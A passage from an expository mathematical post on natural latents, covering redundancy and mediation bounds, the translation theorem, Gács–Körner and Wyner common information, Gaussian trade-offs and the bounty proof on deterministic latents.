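| Total number of heads | 5.1 | 6.1 and 6.1 | 6.1 and 6.1 |

The batches share 3.9 bits, all due to the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. Its stochastic redundancy errors are half a bit each, and larger batches do not reduce them, because doubling the data always adds about half a bit of information about the bias. The deterministic errors are infinite because the bias is a real number with infinitely many digits. One can round the bias, and how coarsely to round it is part of the problem of when natural latents exist.

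The total number of heads is a sufficient statistic for the bias, but it is a worse mediator than a constant. Given the total, the number of heads in the first batch determines the number in the second, so conditioning on the total creates dependence. In an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about the average frequencies of die rolls. They warn that most of the subtle mistakes in using natural latents come from the low-order digits of quantities like these.

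### A mediator determines a redund

Let Λ and Λ′ be any two latents over X₁ and X₂. The theorem is

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

If Λ is nearly a mediator and Λ′ is nearly a redund, then Λ nearly determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell picture Λ as a pipe between the two observables, so any information available at both ends must have passed through it.

The algebraic proof takes three lines.

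1. By the definition of mutual information, H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁). The second term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), since dropping a condition cannot lower entropy.
2. Adding X₂ cannot lower mutual information, so I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ). By the chain rule, the right side equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂).
3. The last of these terms is at most H(Λ′|Λ,X₂), which is at most H(Λ′|X₂).

Adding the pieces gives the theorem.

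The graphical proof, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* also sets out, applies the dangly bit lemma twice. Start from X₁←Λ→X₂, whose slack is the mediation error. Attach a copy of Λ′ to X₁ at a cost of at most H(Λ′|X₁), and another copy to X₂ at a cost of at most H(Λ′|X₂). The result is

Λ′←X₁←Λ→X₂→Λ′.

Now drop X₁ and X₂, which cannot increase the error. What remains is Λ′←Λ→Λ′, and the slack of that graph is H(Λ′|Λ).

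Both proofs give the same bound. The graphical proof is easier to extend to more variables, while the algebraic proof shows what each inequality discards. The bound can't be tightened in general. For example, let A, B and C be independent fair coin flips, with X₁ = (A,C), X₂ = (B,C) and Λ′ = (A,B,C), and let Λ be a constant. Then H(Λ′|Λ) is 3 bits and each of the three terms on the right is 1 bit, so the bound holds with equality.

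The theorem assumes nothing about how Λ and Λ′ depend on each other beyond their separate relations to the observables. This is useful because Alice's latent and Bob's belong to different models, and possibly no one has ever observed them together.

### Smallest mediator, largest redund

Now suppose Λ is a deterministic natural latent with mediation error m and redundancy errors r₁ and r₂. Applying the theorem in both directions gives Λ's main properties.

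Let M be any other mediator, with error μ. Since Λ is a redund,

H(Λ|M) ≤ μ + r₁ + r₂.

So every mediator contains nearly all of Λ, which makes Λ the minimal mediator. Let R be any other redund, with errors ρ₁ and ρ₂. Since Λ is a mediator,

H(R|Λ) ≤ m + ρ₁ + ρ₂.

So Λ contains nearly all of every redund, which makes it the maximal one. If two deterministic natural latents have no error above ε, each has at most 3ε bits of entropy given the other, so a deterministic natural latent is approximately unique.

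In the example with two teams of ten noisy instruments, the teams' readings are independent given θ, and either team's readings leave only 0.0027 bits of uncertainty about θ. Any other variable that makes the two sets of readings conditionally independent must therefore leave at most 0.0054 bits of uncertainty about θ. If each team has only one instrument, the redundancy errors rise to 0.469 bits each and the bound rises to 0.94 bits, which is nearly useless because θ has only 1 bit of entropy.

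The size of a natural latent is also nearly fixed. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* expresses both kinds of error through the entropy of Λ and the information Λ shares with each observable. For two observables, and a latent that is a function of them, subtracting one formula from the other gives

H(Λ) = I(X₁;X₂) + r₁ + r₂ − m.

If the errors are small, the latent's entropy must be close to the information the observables share. The median of Carol's first batch has 1 bit of entropy, but the observables share 3.9 bits, so its errors can't all be small.

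A mediator is minimal to within ε if every other mediator determines it to within ε bits. The same post proves that if such a mediator exists, the mediator with the least entropy is minimal to within 2ε. This could help someone searching for a natural latent, because comparing entropies is much easier than checking a candidate against every possible mediator.

### The translation theorem

We can now answer Alice's question. She and Bob agree on the distribution of X₁ and X₂, and both have latents that mediate between them. If Alice's latent Λᴬ has redundancy errors r₁ and r₂, and Bob's latent Λᴮ has mediation error μ, then

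H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) ≤ μ + r₁ + r₂.

This is the minimality property with Bob's latent as the other mediator, and it holds whatever latent Bob chose.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only an approximate natural latent gives Alice such a guarantee. Suppose that H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) ≤ δ for every exact mediator Λᴮ that Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which is an exact mediator because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so H(Λᴬ|X₁) ≤ δ. He could also use X₂, so H(Λᴬ|X₂) ≤ δ. These are the redundancy conditions, and Alice's latent is a mediator by assumption, so it is an approximate natural latent.

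When Bob's latent mediates exactly, the best guarantee Alice can have lies between the larger of r₁ and r₂ and their sum, so these bounds are within a factor of two of each other.

The first half of the argument never uses the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Without that assumption, the guarantee would also cover latents that explain little or none of the shared information. A constant is a function of every latent Bob could have, and Carol's median is nearly one too, although it leaves 2.9 of the 3.9 shared bits unexplained. Mediation makes Alice's latent worth translating because it requires the latent to explain the shared information, up to the allowed error.

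The guarantee also depends on how much of the dependence between X₁ and X₂ Bob's latent explains. If it leaves one bit unexplained, that bit may be the one Alice's latent captures. The theorem also applies to scientific theories. If a later theory makes the same predictions as an older one about two parts of the world, and explains everything those parts have in common, it will determine the older theory's natural latents over them.

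### How tight is the bound?

In the coin example, the bias is the mediator and the median of the first batch is the redund, so the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias. The mediation error is zero and the first batch determines its own median exactly, so the only error is the uncertainty about that median that remains after seeing the second batch. Wentworth and Lorell computed it by summing over all 1,001² pairs of head counts, and got 0.058 bits. As a rough check, they note that 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has a prior probability of 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit.

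They state the bound as the mediation error plus twice the larger redundancy error, which comes to about 0.12 bits. As an exercise, they ask the reader to halve it by tracking the two redundancy errors separately. In the form proved above this takes no extra work, because one of the errors is zero:

H(median|bias) ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits.

The true value is lower still. For a coin with bias p, the fraction of heads in 1,000 flips is roughly normal around p, with a standard deviation of 0.0158 when p is near one half. The entropy of the median is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.63 bits one standard deviation away and 0.16 bits two away. With p measured in standard deviations, the area under this entropy curve is 2.61, so the average over the uniform prior is 2.61 × 0.0158, or about 0.041 bits.

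| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Bound with the larger redundancy error counted twice | 0.12 |
| Bound with the two errors tracked separately | 0.058 |
| True value of H(median given bias) | 0.041 |

The remaining gap is a factor of √2. Predicting the first median from the second batch involves the sampling error of both batches, so the variance is twice what it would be for someone who knows the bias and faces the error of only one. The gap of 0.017 bits is how much learning the bias would still add for someone who has seen the second batch. Larger batches reduce all three numbers in proportion to 1/√n but don't change their ratios.

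### What the stochastic version guarantees

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell use stochastic redundancy. The theorem then needs a further condition, that Λ and Λ′ are independent given the observables. The conclusion is weaker as well. It limits

I(Λ′;X₁,X₂|Λ),

the information about the observables that Λ′ has and Λ lacks. They bound it by twice the sum of the errors, but the algebra from the deterministic case does a little better. Split the quantity into

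I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₂|Λ,X₁).

The first term is at most I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂), by the same steps as before. The second is at most I(Λ′;X₂|X₁), because the latents are independent given the observables. Their sum is again at most the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ′.

Without the extra condition, the theorem can fail by a full bit even when the mediation and redundancy errors are both zero. Let X₁, X₂ and Λ be independent fair coin flips, and let Λ′ record whether Λ and X₁ differ. Λ mediates because there is no dependence between X₁ and X₂ to explain. Λ′ is trivially redundant because it is independent of both observables. But Λ and Λ′ together determine X₁, so I(Λ′;X₁,X₂|Λ) is 1 bit.

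Alice can always rule out such cases by replacing her latent with a fresh sample from its distribution given the observables, using random numbers independent of both the observables and Bob's latent. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the observables as the old one, and it is independent of Bob's latent given the observables.

Bob's latent is guaranteed to contain nearly everything that Alice's does about X₁ and X₂, and from it he could generate a substitute for hers that relates to the observables in almost the same way. However, he can't necessarily recover the value of her latent. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with three latents for a long run of coin flips: the bias alone, the bias together with the roll of an unrelated die, and the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a certain day in 2033. If one is a stochastic natural latent, then so are the others,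 with the same errors. All three contain the same information about the coin, but someone who knows the bias and the die roll still can't work out the rainfall.

For any pair of latents,

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁,X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁,X₂),

so the stronger guarantee costs only the leftover noise, which is at most H(Λ′|X₁,X₂). A stochastic natural latent that the observables nearly determine is therefore approximately unique too. Whether one can always exchange a noisy latent for a deterministic one at a bounded cost is a harder problem.

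### Many observables

If each of n observables nearly determines Λ′ alone, the number n does no harm, because we can apply the two-variable theorem to whichever pair gives the smallest bound. But a single observable often carries very little. One roll of a die hardly narrows down its bias, though any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give almost the same estimate as all of them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use a weaker form of redundancy, in which one can drop any one observable and lose little information about the latent:

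r_j = I(Λ′;X_j | all the other observables).

The proof now has a step for each observable, and their bound grows with n. Write m for the total mediation error, which is the slack of the graph with an arrow from Λ to every observable. The chain rule then gives

I(Λ′;X₁,…,X_n|Λ) ≤ (n − 1)·m + r₁ + … + r_n

for latents that are independent given the observables. With two observables this is the earlier bound.

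The bound needs the factor n − 1. Take 1,000 coins, of which 999 are fair and independent and the last is set so that the number of heads is even. Let Λ be a constant and let Λ′ be the whole sequence. Any 999 coins determine the remaining one, so every r_j is zero, and m is only 1 bit. But Λ′ carries 999 bits more information about the coins than Λ, which carries none.

Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the observables, for example into the first 500 rolls and the last 500. This leaves two redundancy errors and a single mediation error, which is no larger than m. Grouping works by imposing a stricter condition on the latent, since either half of the rolls must now approximately determine it, where before 999 rolls had to. In the example with the even number of heads, with the whole sequence as the latent, the new condition fails by 499 bits.

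They expect grouping to give much better bounds for the die. How much it helps depends on which errors are present. For 1,000 flips of Carol's coin, with the bias as the latent and an exact mediator, each r_j is about 0.0007 bits and the sum is 0.72 bits. If the flips are grouped into two halves, each half contributes 0.5 bits, so the bound is 1 bit, which is slightly worse. Grouping helps when mediation is imperfect, because the mediation error no longer counts up to 999 times.

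Grouping also makes deterministic redundancy possible. Suppose Λ′ is a bit that records whether the coin favours heads. One flip leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so a pair of flips gives a bound of 1.6 bits, which is more than the one bit Λ′ can contain. Five hundred flips leave 0.058 bits, so two groups of that size give a bound of 0.12 bits.

### Limits of the guarantee

Conditional entropy is an average, so it can be low even if some values of the known variable leave a lot of uncertainty. Averaged over all possible biases, the median has 0.041 bits of entropy once the bias is known, but if the coin is fair, the median is still as uncertain as a coin flip. In the same way, if H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) is 0.01 bits, some rare values of Bob's latent may give no information about Alice's. By Markov's inequality, the values of Λᴮ that leave more than half a bit of uncertainty about Λᴬ have a total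 probability of at most 2%.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies that some function of one latent equals the other with high probability. It does for latents with finitely many values, because the best guess of Λ′ from Λ is wrong with probability at most H(Λ′|Λ) in bits. For example, guessing the more likely median from the bias is wrong 1.3% of the time, within the limit of 4.1%. But being able to guess a latent with high probability does not imply low conditional entropy when the latent is large. A 1,000-bit latent can have 10 bits of entropy given an observable that reveals it 99% of the time, so it would not count as approximately natural.

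The theorem also doesn't help anyone find or compute the function. Bob's latent could be an encrypted copy of Alice's that contains enough information to decrypt it, but only through an impossibly long search. The conditional entropy would be zero, yet Bob still couldn't translate. Wentworth and Lorell describe translation as guaranteed in principle, and note that two speakers still have to discover which words refer to which latents.

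Finally, Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂ and assign exactly the same joint distribution to them. All the entropies in the theorem refer to that distribution. If Bob's differs even slightly, a latent that mediates perfectly in his model may leave a mediation error in Alice's, and a small difference in probabilities does not guarantee a small error.

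## When does an approximately natural latent exist?

Alice's guarantee is useful only if she has a natural latent, and most pairs of observables do not have an exact one. Two measures of common information from the 1970s determine when an exact natural latent exists. They also limit how small the errors can be when none exists.

### The exact case

Suppose X₁ and X₂ have this joint distribution.

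| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| X₁ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The table splits into two blocks. X₁ and X₂ always fall in the same block, so either one determines the block label. Within each block the rows are proportional, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given the label. The label is therefore an exact natural latent. Its entropy is 1 bit, which equals the mutual information between X₁ and X₂.

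Both features of the table matter. If we change the top left block to 0.25 and 0.15 in the first row and 0 and 0.10 in the second, either observable still determines the label, but the observables now share 1.118 bits, of which the label leaves 0.118 unexplained. If we instead put a small probability in every empty cell, neither observable determines the label.

### Two measures of common information

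Suppose Alice sees X₁, Bob sees X₂, and each computes a value without communicating. The two values must always match. Gács–Körner common information is the largest entropy that such a value can have:

K = max H(f(X₁)), where f(X₁) = g(X₂) with certainty.

The best choice is the label of the finest blocks that the table splits into. This label is the Gács–Körner common part from the discussion of the intersection property, so K is the entropy of the largest exact redund.

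Wyner's common information is the least information that an exact mediator can carry about the observables:

C = min I(X₁,X₂;W), where I(X₁;X₂|W) = 0.

Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, describe a task in which two machines that cannot communicate must produce long sequences of X₁ and X₂ with nearly the right joint distribution. Each machine has its own source of randomness, and C is the number of shared random bits they need per pair. Tan's lecture slides (2021), *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation*, reproduce the first page of Wyner's 1975 paper, where Wyner considers extracting a common value first and rejects this approach because it "does not work" for arbitrary pairs.

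Mutual information always lies between the two measures:

K ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ C.

For the left inequality, let U be the block label. Since X₁ and X₂ each determine U,

I(X₁;X₂) = I(X₁,U;X₂) = H(U) + I(X₁;X₂|U) ≥ H(U) = K.

For the right-hand inequality, let W be any exact mediator. Then X₁→W→X₂ is a Markov chain, so the data processing inequality gives I(X₁;X₂) ≤ I(X₁;W), which is at most I(X₁,X₂;W).

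An exact natural latent exists only if all three quantities are equal. By the double Markov property, a latent with no redundancy error is independent of the observables given U, so it carries at most K bits about them. An exact mediator carries at least C bits. A latent that meets both conditions therefore requires C ≤ K, which is possible only when all three quantities are equal.

Conversely, if K = I(X₁;X₂), the first proof shows that U leaves no mediation error, so U is an exact natural latent. If I(X₁;X₂) = C, the best mediator W satisfies I(X₁;W) = I(X₁,X₂;W), so X₂ gives no further information about W once X₁ is known. The same holds with X₁ and X₂ exchanged, so W is an exact natural latent. Therefore K = I(X₁;X₂) if and only if I(X₁;X₂) = C, as Yu and Tan prove.

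### One percent of noise

Let X₁ be a fair bit, and let X₂ differ from it with probability 0.01. All four pairs of values are possible, so the table is a single block and K = 0. The mutual information is 1 − h(0.01) = 0.919 bits.

Wyner found the best mediator for this case. Start with a hidden fair bit W and flip it independently to produce X₁ and X₂, each time with probability

a = (1 − √(1 − 2·0.01))/2 ≈ 0.00503.

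The two results then differ with probability 2a(1 − a) = 0.01, as required. The common information is

C = 1 + h(0.01) − 2h(a) ≈ 0.990 bits.

Without noise, all three measures would equal 1 bit, and the bit itself would be an exact natural latent. With 1% noise, K is zero, so no exact natural latent exists. Some latents still have small errors. These are listed here in bits, with the redundancy error given X₁ before the one given X₂.

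| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors | Deterministic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.919 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0 and 0.081 | 0 and 0.081 |
| Wyner's hidden bit W | 0 | 0.035 and 0.035 | 0.046 and 0.046 |

The copy of X₁ accounts for all the dependence between the observables, unlike the constant latent, which accounts for none. The copy's only error is 0.081 bits. If Alice uses this copy as her latent, any exact mediator Bob uses determines it to within 0.081 bits. W has a smaller largest error because it treats the observables symmetrically. When they agree, W almost always equals their common value, and when they disagree, W is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

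These errors grow with the amount of data. For 1,000 independent pairs of noisy bits, the copy of the first sequence has a redundancy error of 81 bits, although the sequences share 919 bits. Allowing rare disagreements does not help Alice and Bob extract common values from long sequences. Yu and Tan recount Gács and Körner's result that, as the allowed probability of disagreement tends to zero, the entropy Alice and Bob can extract per pair tends to K, which is zero here. An error of 81 bits is 9% of the shared information, which may be small enough for some uses but is far too large if Alice wants Bob to recover the exact sequence.

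Yu and Tan discuss a relaxed version of K in which Alice computes a value U from X₁, possibly using randomness, and U must satisfy H(U|X₂) ≤ δ. For the noisy bit, K is zero, but the relaxed quantity is one full bit once δ reaches 0.081.

### The trade-off between the errors

Let m be the mediation error as before, and let r₁ and r₂ now be the stochastic redundancy errors. The earlier formula for a latent's entropy then extends to any latent over any two observables with finite mutual information:

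r₁ + r₂ = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(X₁;X₂) + m.

The proof uses the chain rule twice. The first use gives r₁ = I(X₁,X₂;Λ) − I(X₁;Λ). The second expands I(X₁;X₂,Λ) in both orders, which gives r₂ = I(X₁;Λ) + m − I(X₁;X₂). Adding the two equations gives the identity.

It follows that the smallest total redundancy error r₁ + r₂ of an exact mediator is C − I(X₁;X₂), and the smallest mediation error m of a latent with no redundancy error is I(X₁;X₂) − K. These are the two gaps in the inequality K ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ C. For the noisy bit, they are 0.070 bits and 0.919 bits, respectively.

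In the noisy instruments example, two readings of θ disagree with probability 0.18. Wyner's formula then gives a = 0.1, which equals the instruments' error rate, so θ itself is the best mediator in Wyner's sense. It carries 0.742 bits about the readings, which share 0.320 bits. Its total redundancy error is 0.422 bits, and no other exact mediator can have a lower one.

Allowing some mediation error can reduce the redundancy errors. Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, study a relaxed version of C:

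C_γ = min I(X₁,X₂;W), where I(X₁;X₂|W) ≤ γ.

Any latent with a mediation error of at most γ must therefore satisfy

r₁ + r₂ ≥ C_γ − I(X₁;X₂) + γ.

This follows directly from the identity when the mediation error equals γ. It also holds for smaller mediation errors, because the right side never increases as γ grows from zero to I(X₁;X₂).

For most distributions, C_γ has no known formula. Sula and Gastpar found one for jointly Gaussian observables. If their correlation is ρ, between 0 and 1, then for γ up to I(X₁;X₂)

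C_γ = ½ log₂ [(1 + ρ)(1 − α) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + α))], with α = √(1 − 2^(−2γ)).

The hard part of the proof is to show that no other kind of latent can do better than a Gaussian one. To get the bound on redundancy, substitute

I(X₁;X₂) = −½ log₂[(1 − ρ)(1 + ρ)] and γ = −½ log₂[(1 − α)(1 + α)].

The factors 1 − ρ and 1 − α cancel, leaving

r₁ + r₂ ≥ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + α)].

The larger redundancy error is therefore at least

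½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + α)].

A symmetric latent Λ attains this bound. Λ is standard normal, and each observable is σΛ + √(1 − σ²)·Nᵢ, where N₁ and N₂ are standard normal noises with correlation α, and σ² = (ρ − α)/(1 − α). The observables then have correlation ρ overall and α given Λ, so the mediation error is γ. The redundancy errors are equal by symmetry. With ρ = 0.9, the observables share 1.198 bits, and the trade-off is as follows:

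| Mediation error, bits | Smallest redundancy error for each observable, bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.01 | 0.383 |
| 0.1 | 0.241 |
| 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 |
| 1.198 | 0 |

The first small concession on mediation helps most. Leaving 0.1 bits unexplained, about 8% of the shared information, nearly halves the redundancy error. If all three errors must be at most ε, a suitable latent exists only if ε is at least

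½ log₂[(1 + ρ)²/(1 + 2ρ)].

| Correlation ρ | Shared information, bits | Redundancy error of the best exact mediator, bits | Smallest ε, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.292 | 0.085 |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0.463 | 0.183 |
| 0.99 | 2.826 | 0.496 | 0.205 |
| Approaching 1 | Unbounded | Approaching 0.5 | Approaching 0.208 |

The smallest ε never exceeds 0.208 bits, while the shared information grows without limit. At ρ = 0.99, the best balanced latent explains about 93% of what the observables share, compared with 59% at ρ = 0.5. Strongly correlated observables therefore have good approximate natural latents relative to the information they share, even though their absolute errors are larger.

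As ρ approaches 1, the redundancy error of the best exact mediator approaches half a bit for each observable. At exactly ρ = 1 it drops to zero, because either observable can serve as the latent. The bias of Carol's coin also had errors of half a bit for each batch, however large the batches were. The noisy bit has no such jump. The total redundancy error of W is 0.070 bits at 1% noise and 0.010 at 0.1%, and it tends to zero with the noise. Two real-valued measurements can agree to more and more digits and still differ in later ones, whereas a single bit has no later digits.

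*Introduction*, the first post in a 2026 series on Gaussian natural latents, states that when the correlation is imperfect, a latent with no redundancy error is independent of all the observables. For two observables, this follows from the argument behind the double Markov property, which shows that either observable alone determines the distribution of Λ given both. If that distribution varied with the observables, the probability of some event about Λ would be a non-constant function of X₁ that always equals a function of X₂. These two functions would have correlation 1, but functions of two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ cannot have a correlation above |ρ|.

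The post also covers observables with several features. As in the Gaussian bottleneck, these observables split into independent pairs with different correlations, and Sula and Gastpar show how best to divide the allowed mediation error among the pairs. Each pair gets an equal share until a weak pair's share reaches its mutual information, and then the latent drops that pair. For example, if two pairs have correlations 0.9 and 0.3, the weaker pair has 0.068 bits of mutual information. Once the allowed mediation error exceeds twice that, 0.136 bits, the best latent describes only the stronger pair.

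*Introduction* combines this with the observation that correlations between separated observers weaken with distance, and predicts that shared concepts will lose their components one at a time instead of gradually blurring. The prediction is for Gaussian variables, and the post states that the real world is not even approximately Gaussian. The formulas also use stochastic redundancy. A real-valued Gaussian latent has infinite deterministic redundancy errors, and whether a deterministic latent can do nearly as well is a separate problem.

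*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* describes the trade-off for deterministic latents in terms of the latent's entropy. One can add information without causing redundancy error while the latent's entropy is below that of the largest exact redund, and remove information without causing mediation error while it is above that of the smallest exact mediator. The post concludes that an approximate natural latent exists exactly when these two thresholds are close.

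An approximately natural latent exists if an exact mediator M and an exact redund R have nearly equal entropies. An exact mediator determines every exact redund, so H(M|R) = H(M) − H(R), and when this difference is small, R nearly determines M. Each observable determines R, so it nearly determines M too. An approximately natural latent can also exist when the entropies are far apart. For the noisy bit, the largest exact redund has no entropy and every exact mediator has at least 0.990 bits, yet the copy of X₁ has no error above 0.081. To work as a test for approximate latents, the entropy comparison must also allow approximate redunds and mediators.

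### The Gray–Wyner network

A communication problem that Gray and Wyner introduced in 1974 gives these errors a practical meaning. A sender observes long sequences of X₁ and X₂. One receiver wants the first sequence and the other wants the second. The sender can transmit a common message to both receivers and a private message to each. Let R₀ be the rate of the common message and R₁ and R₂ the private rates, in bits per pair. Gray and Wyner proved that, apart from arbitrarily small excesses, the achievable rates are those for which some variable W satisfies

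R₀ ≥ I(X₁,X₂;W), R₁ ≥ H(X₁|W), R₂ ≥ H(X₂|W).

If all three hold with equality, the chain rule gives

R₀ + R₁ + R₂ = H(X₁,X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|W),

R₀ + R₁ = H(X₁) + I(W;X₂|X₁).

The mediation error is therefore the number of extra bits the sender transmits compared with compressing both sequences together. Each redundancy error is the number of bits a receiver has to take in beyond its own compressed sequence. An exact natural latent would eliminate these extra bits.

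For the noisy bit, if W is constant, the sender transmits 2 bits per pair, compared with a minimum of 1.081. If W is X₁, the sender transmits the minimum, but the second receiver takes in 1.081 bits per symbol to recover a sequence that needs only 1. If W is Wyner's hidden bit, the sender also transmits the minimum, and each receiver takes in 1.035 bits.

### Estimating common information from data

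C is difficult to compute even when the joint distribution is known. A mixture of two exact mediators need not be an exact mediator, so the minimization is not convex. Having to learn from samples makes the problem harder. Compressing each observable first may simplify it. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) shows that one can compute both kinds of common information from separate features of X₁ and X₂, provided that the features are sufficient for the dependence between them.

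*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) trains neural networks on pairs of images that share some features and differ in others. An encoder for each image produces a common part and a unique part, and a decoder reconstructs both images from these parts. The training loss penalizes differences between the two encoders' distributions for the common part.

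The method allows the common part to be a random function of each image. If its distribution must be exactly the same given either image, this randomness does not increase the amount of common information, by the double Markov property. The method can find approximate common features in noisy data because it penalizes differences between the two distributions instead of requiring them to be equal. If the first encoder generates the common part Λ, the average KL divergence from the first encoder's distribution to the second's is at least I(Λ;X₁|X₂), so a small penalty guarantees a small redundancy error.

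Kleinman and colleagues tested the method on two sets of synthetic images. In the first, the floor, wall and object colours varied independently between the paired images, and the other features were shared. In the second, only the horizontal and vertical positions varied independently. The method separated the shared features from the unique ones in both sets. These tests were favourable because the shared and unique features were independent, which corresponds to the exact block case. The method's theoretical guarantee covers only the separation of shared from unique information, not the separation of shared features from one another.

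de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026), in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*, build a neural version of the network for pairs of computer vision tasks. One channel carries information that both tasks use, and each task also has a private channel. The training objective adds the errors on the two tasks to a weighted sum of the rates,

βR₀ + R₁ + R₂.

Setting β = 1 minimizes the total bits sent, while β = 2 minimizes the total bits received, since both receivers get the common message. Values in between trade mediation error against redundancy error. Across six vision benchmarks, the codec substantially reduced duplicated information and consistently did better than coding the two tasks separately. Its outputs only need to be good enough for the tasks, so these results compare compression methods and don't measure the exact common information in the images.

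A failed search for an approximate natural latent usually leaves open whether a better latent exists. The post *calculating natural latents via resampling* constructs a latent whose errors are within some bounds of those of any Pareto-best latent, meaning one for which no error can be reduced without increasing another. If the constructed latent's errors are large enough, the bounds rule out a very good approximate natural latent.

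## Can a noisy latent be replaced by a deterministic one?

Alice's latent can be natural and still contain noise that no observation reveals. Bob's latent then contains nearly everything hers does about the observables, but he may be unable to work out her latent's value. Under Wentworth and Lorell's definitions, her latent is a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture that if some latent has mediation and stochastic redundancy errors of at most ε, then some latent, possibly a different one, has mediation and deterministic redundancy errors of roughly ε. They would have accepted a bound 2 or 3 times larger, but it had to hold for large errors as well as small ones.

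The two definitions differ only by H(Λ|X₁,X₂). This term is zero when Λ is a function of (X₁,X₂), so such a latent has the same errors under both definitions. The conjecture is therefore that functions of (X₁,X₂) do nearly as well as latents that use extra randomness.

Carol's coin is a good test. The bias has stochastic errors of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, but its deterministic errors are infinite. Alice could instead divide the possible fractions of heads into bins and record which bin the first batch falls into. If each bin is w standard errors wide, the three errors add up to about

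log₂ w − 2.55 + 7.37/w bits.

Narrow bins explain more of what the batches share, but the second batch predicts them less well. The best width is about 5.1 standard errors, which gives about 19 bins. At that width, the mediation error is 0.53 bits, the first batch determines the bin exactly, and the second leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it. The total is 1.25 bits, compared with 3.9 for a constant latent. The best noisy latent has three errors of about 0.208 bits each, or 0.62 in total, so removing the noise roughly doubles the total error. More flips do not change that factor much.

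### The exact case

If both stochastic redundancy errors are zero, the double Markov property provides the replacement. There is a label U that X₁ and X₂ each determine, and Λ is independent of the observables given U. U also mediates at least as well as Λ, because

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = H(U|Λ) + I(X₁;X₂|U).

We prove this by adding U to both observables, which changes nothing because each already determines U. The chain rule then splits off H(U|Λ), and Λ drops out of the remaining term because it adds no information once U is known.

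Cryptographers had this result more than a decade before the bounty. *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling* (2012) studies the same three errors under the name "region of tension", and proves that if any latent makes all three zero, a deterministic one does too. *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity* (2014) says that such a latent "perfectly resolves" the pair. The 2012 paper also notes that, for any pair of observables, any two of the three errors can be made zero. A constant latent removes both redundancy errors, and a copy of either observable removes the mediation error and one redundancy error.

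The exact argument does not survive small errors, because the slightest noise can leave U constant.

### The August 2025 proof

Four months after announcing the bounty, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which gives a two-part proof with a factor of 9.

The first half removes one redundancy error by resampling. Given X₂, draw a new latent Λ′ from P(λ|x₂), ignoring X₁. Then X₁ adds nothing about Λ′ once X₂ is known, so that error is exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, argued that the other redundancy error is at most 9ε. The mediation error obeys the same bound by symmetry. The new joint distribution is

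P(x₁,x₂)P(λ|x₂) = P(x₂,λ)P(x₁|x₂),

so one could equally well have kept Λ and resampled X₁ from X₂. The three stochastic conditions require each of X₁, X₂ and Λ to mediate between the other two, so exchanging X₁ and Λ turns the redundancy bound into a mediation bound.

The second half is a search for a Pareto-optimal latent that keeps the zero error. It minimizes a weighted sum of the three errors by setting the derivative to zero. Suppose every pair (x₁,x₂) has positive probability, and λ and λ′ can both occur with the same x₂. The derivative condition then implies that P(x₁|λ)/P(x₁|λ′) is the same for every x₁. Both are probability distributions over x₁, so they must be equal, and merging λ and λ′ makes no error worse. After all such mergers, each x₂ occurs with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X₂. Its errors would be 0 for redundancy given X₂ and at most 9ε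 for the other two conditions.

### Why resampling fails

The 9ε bound has a three-step proof.

1. Replace Λ with a latent that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. All the errors shrink by the factor p. If the bound failed for any latent, it would therefore also fail for one with arbitrarily small errors, so it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
2. For two distributions that are very close, the KL divergence in nats is about twice the squared Hellinger distance.
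3. Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality. Three steps lead from the distribution of Λ′ given X₂ to its distribution given X₁, and each has an average length of at most √(ε/2). The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice its square is 9ε.

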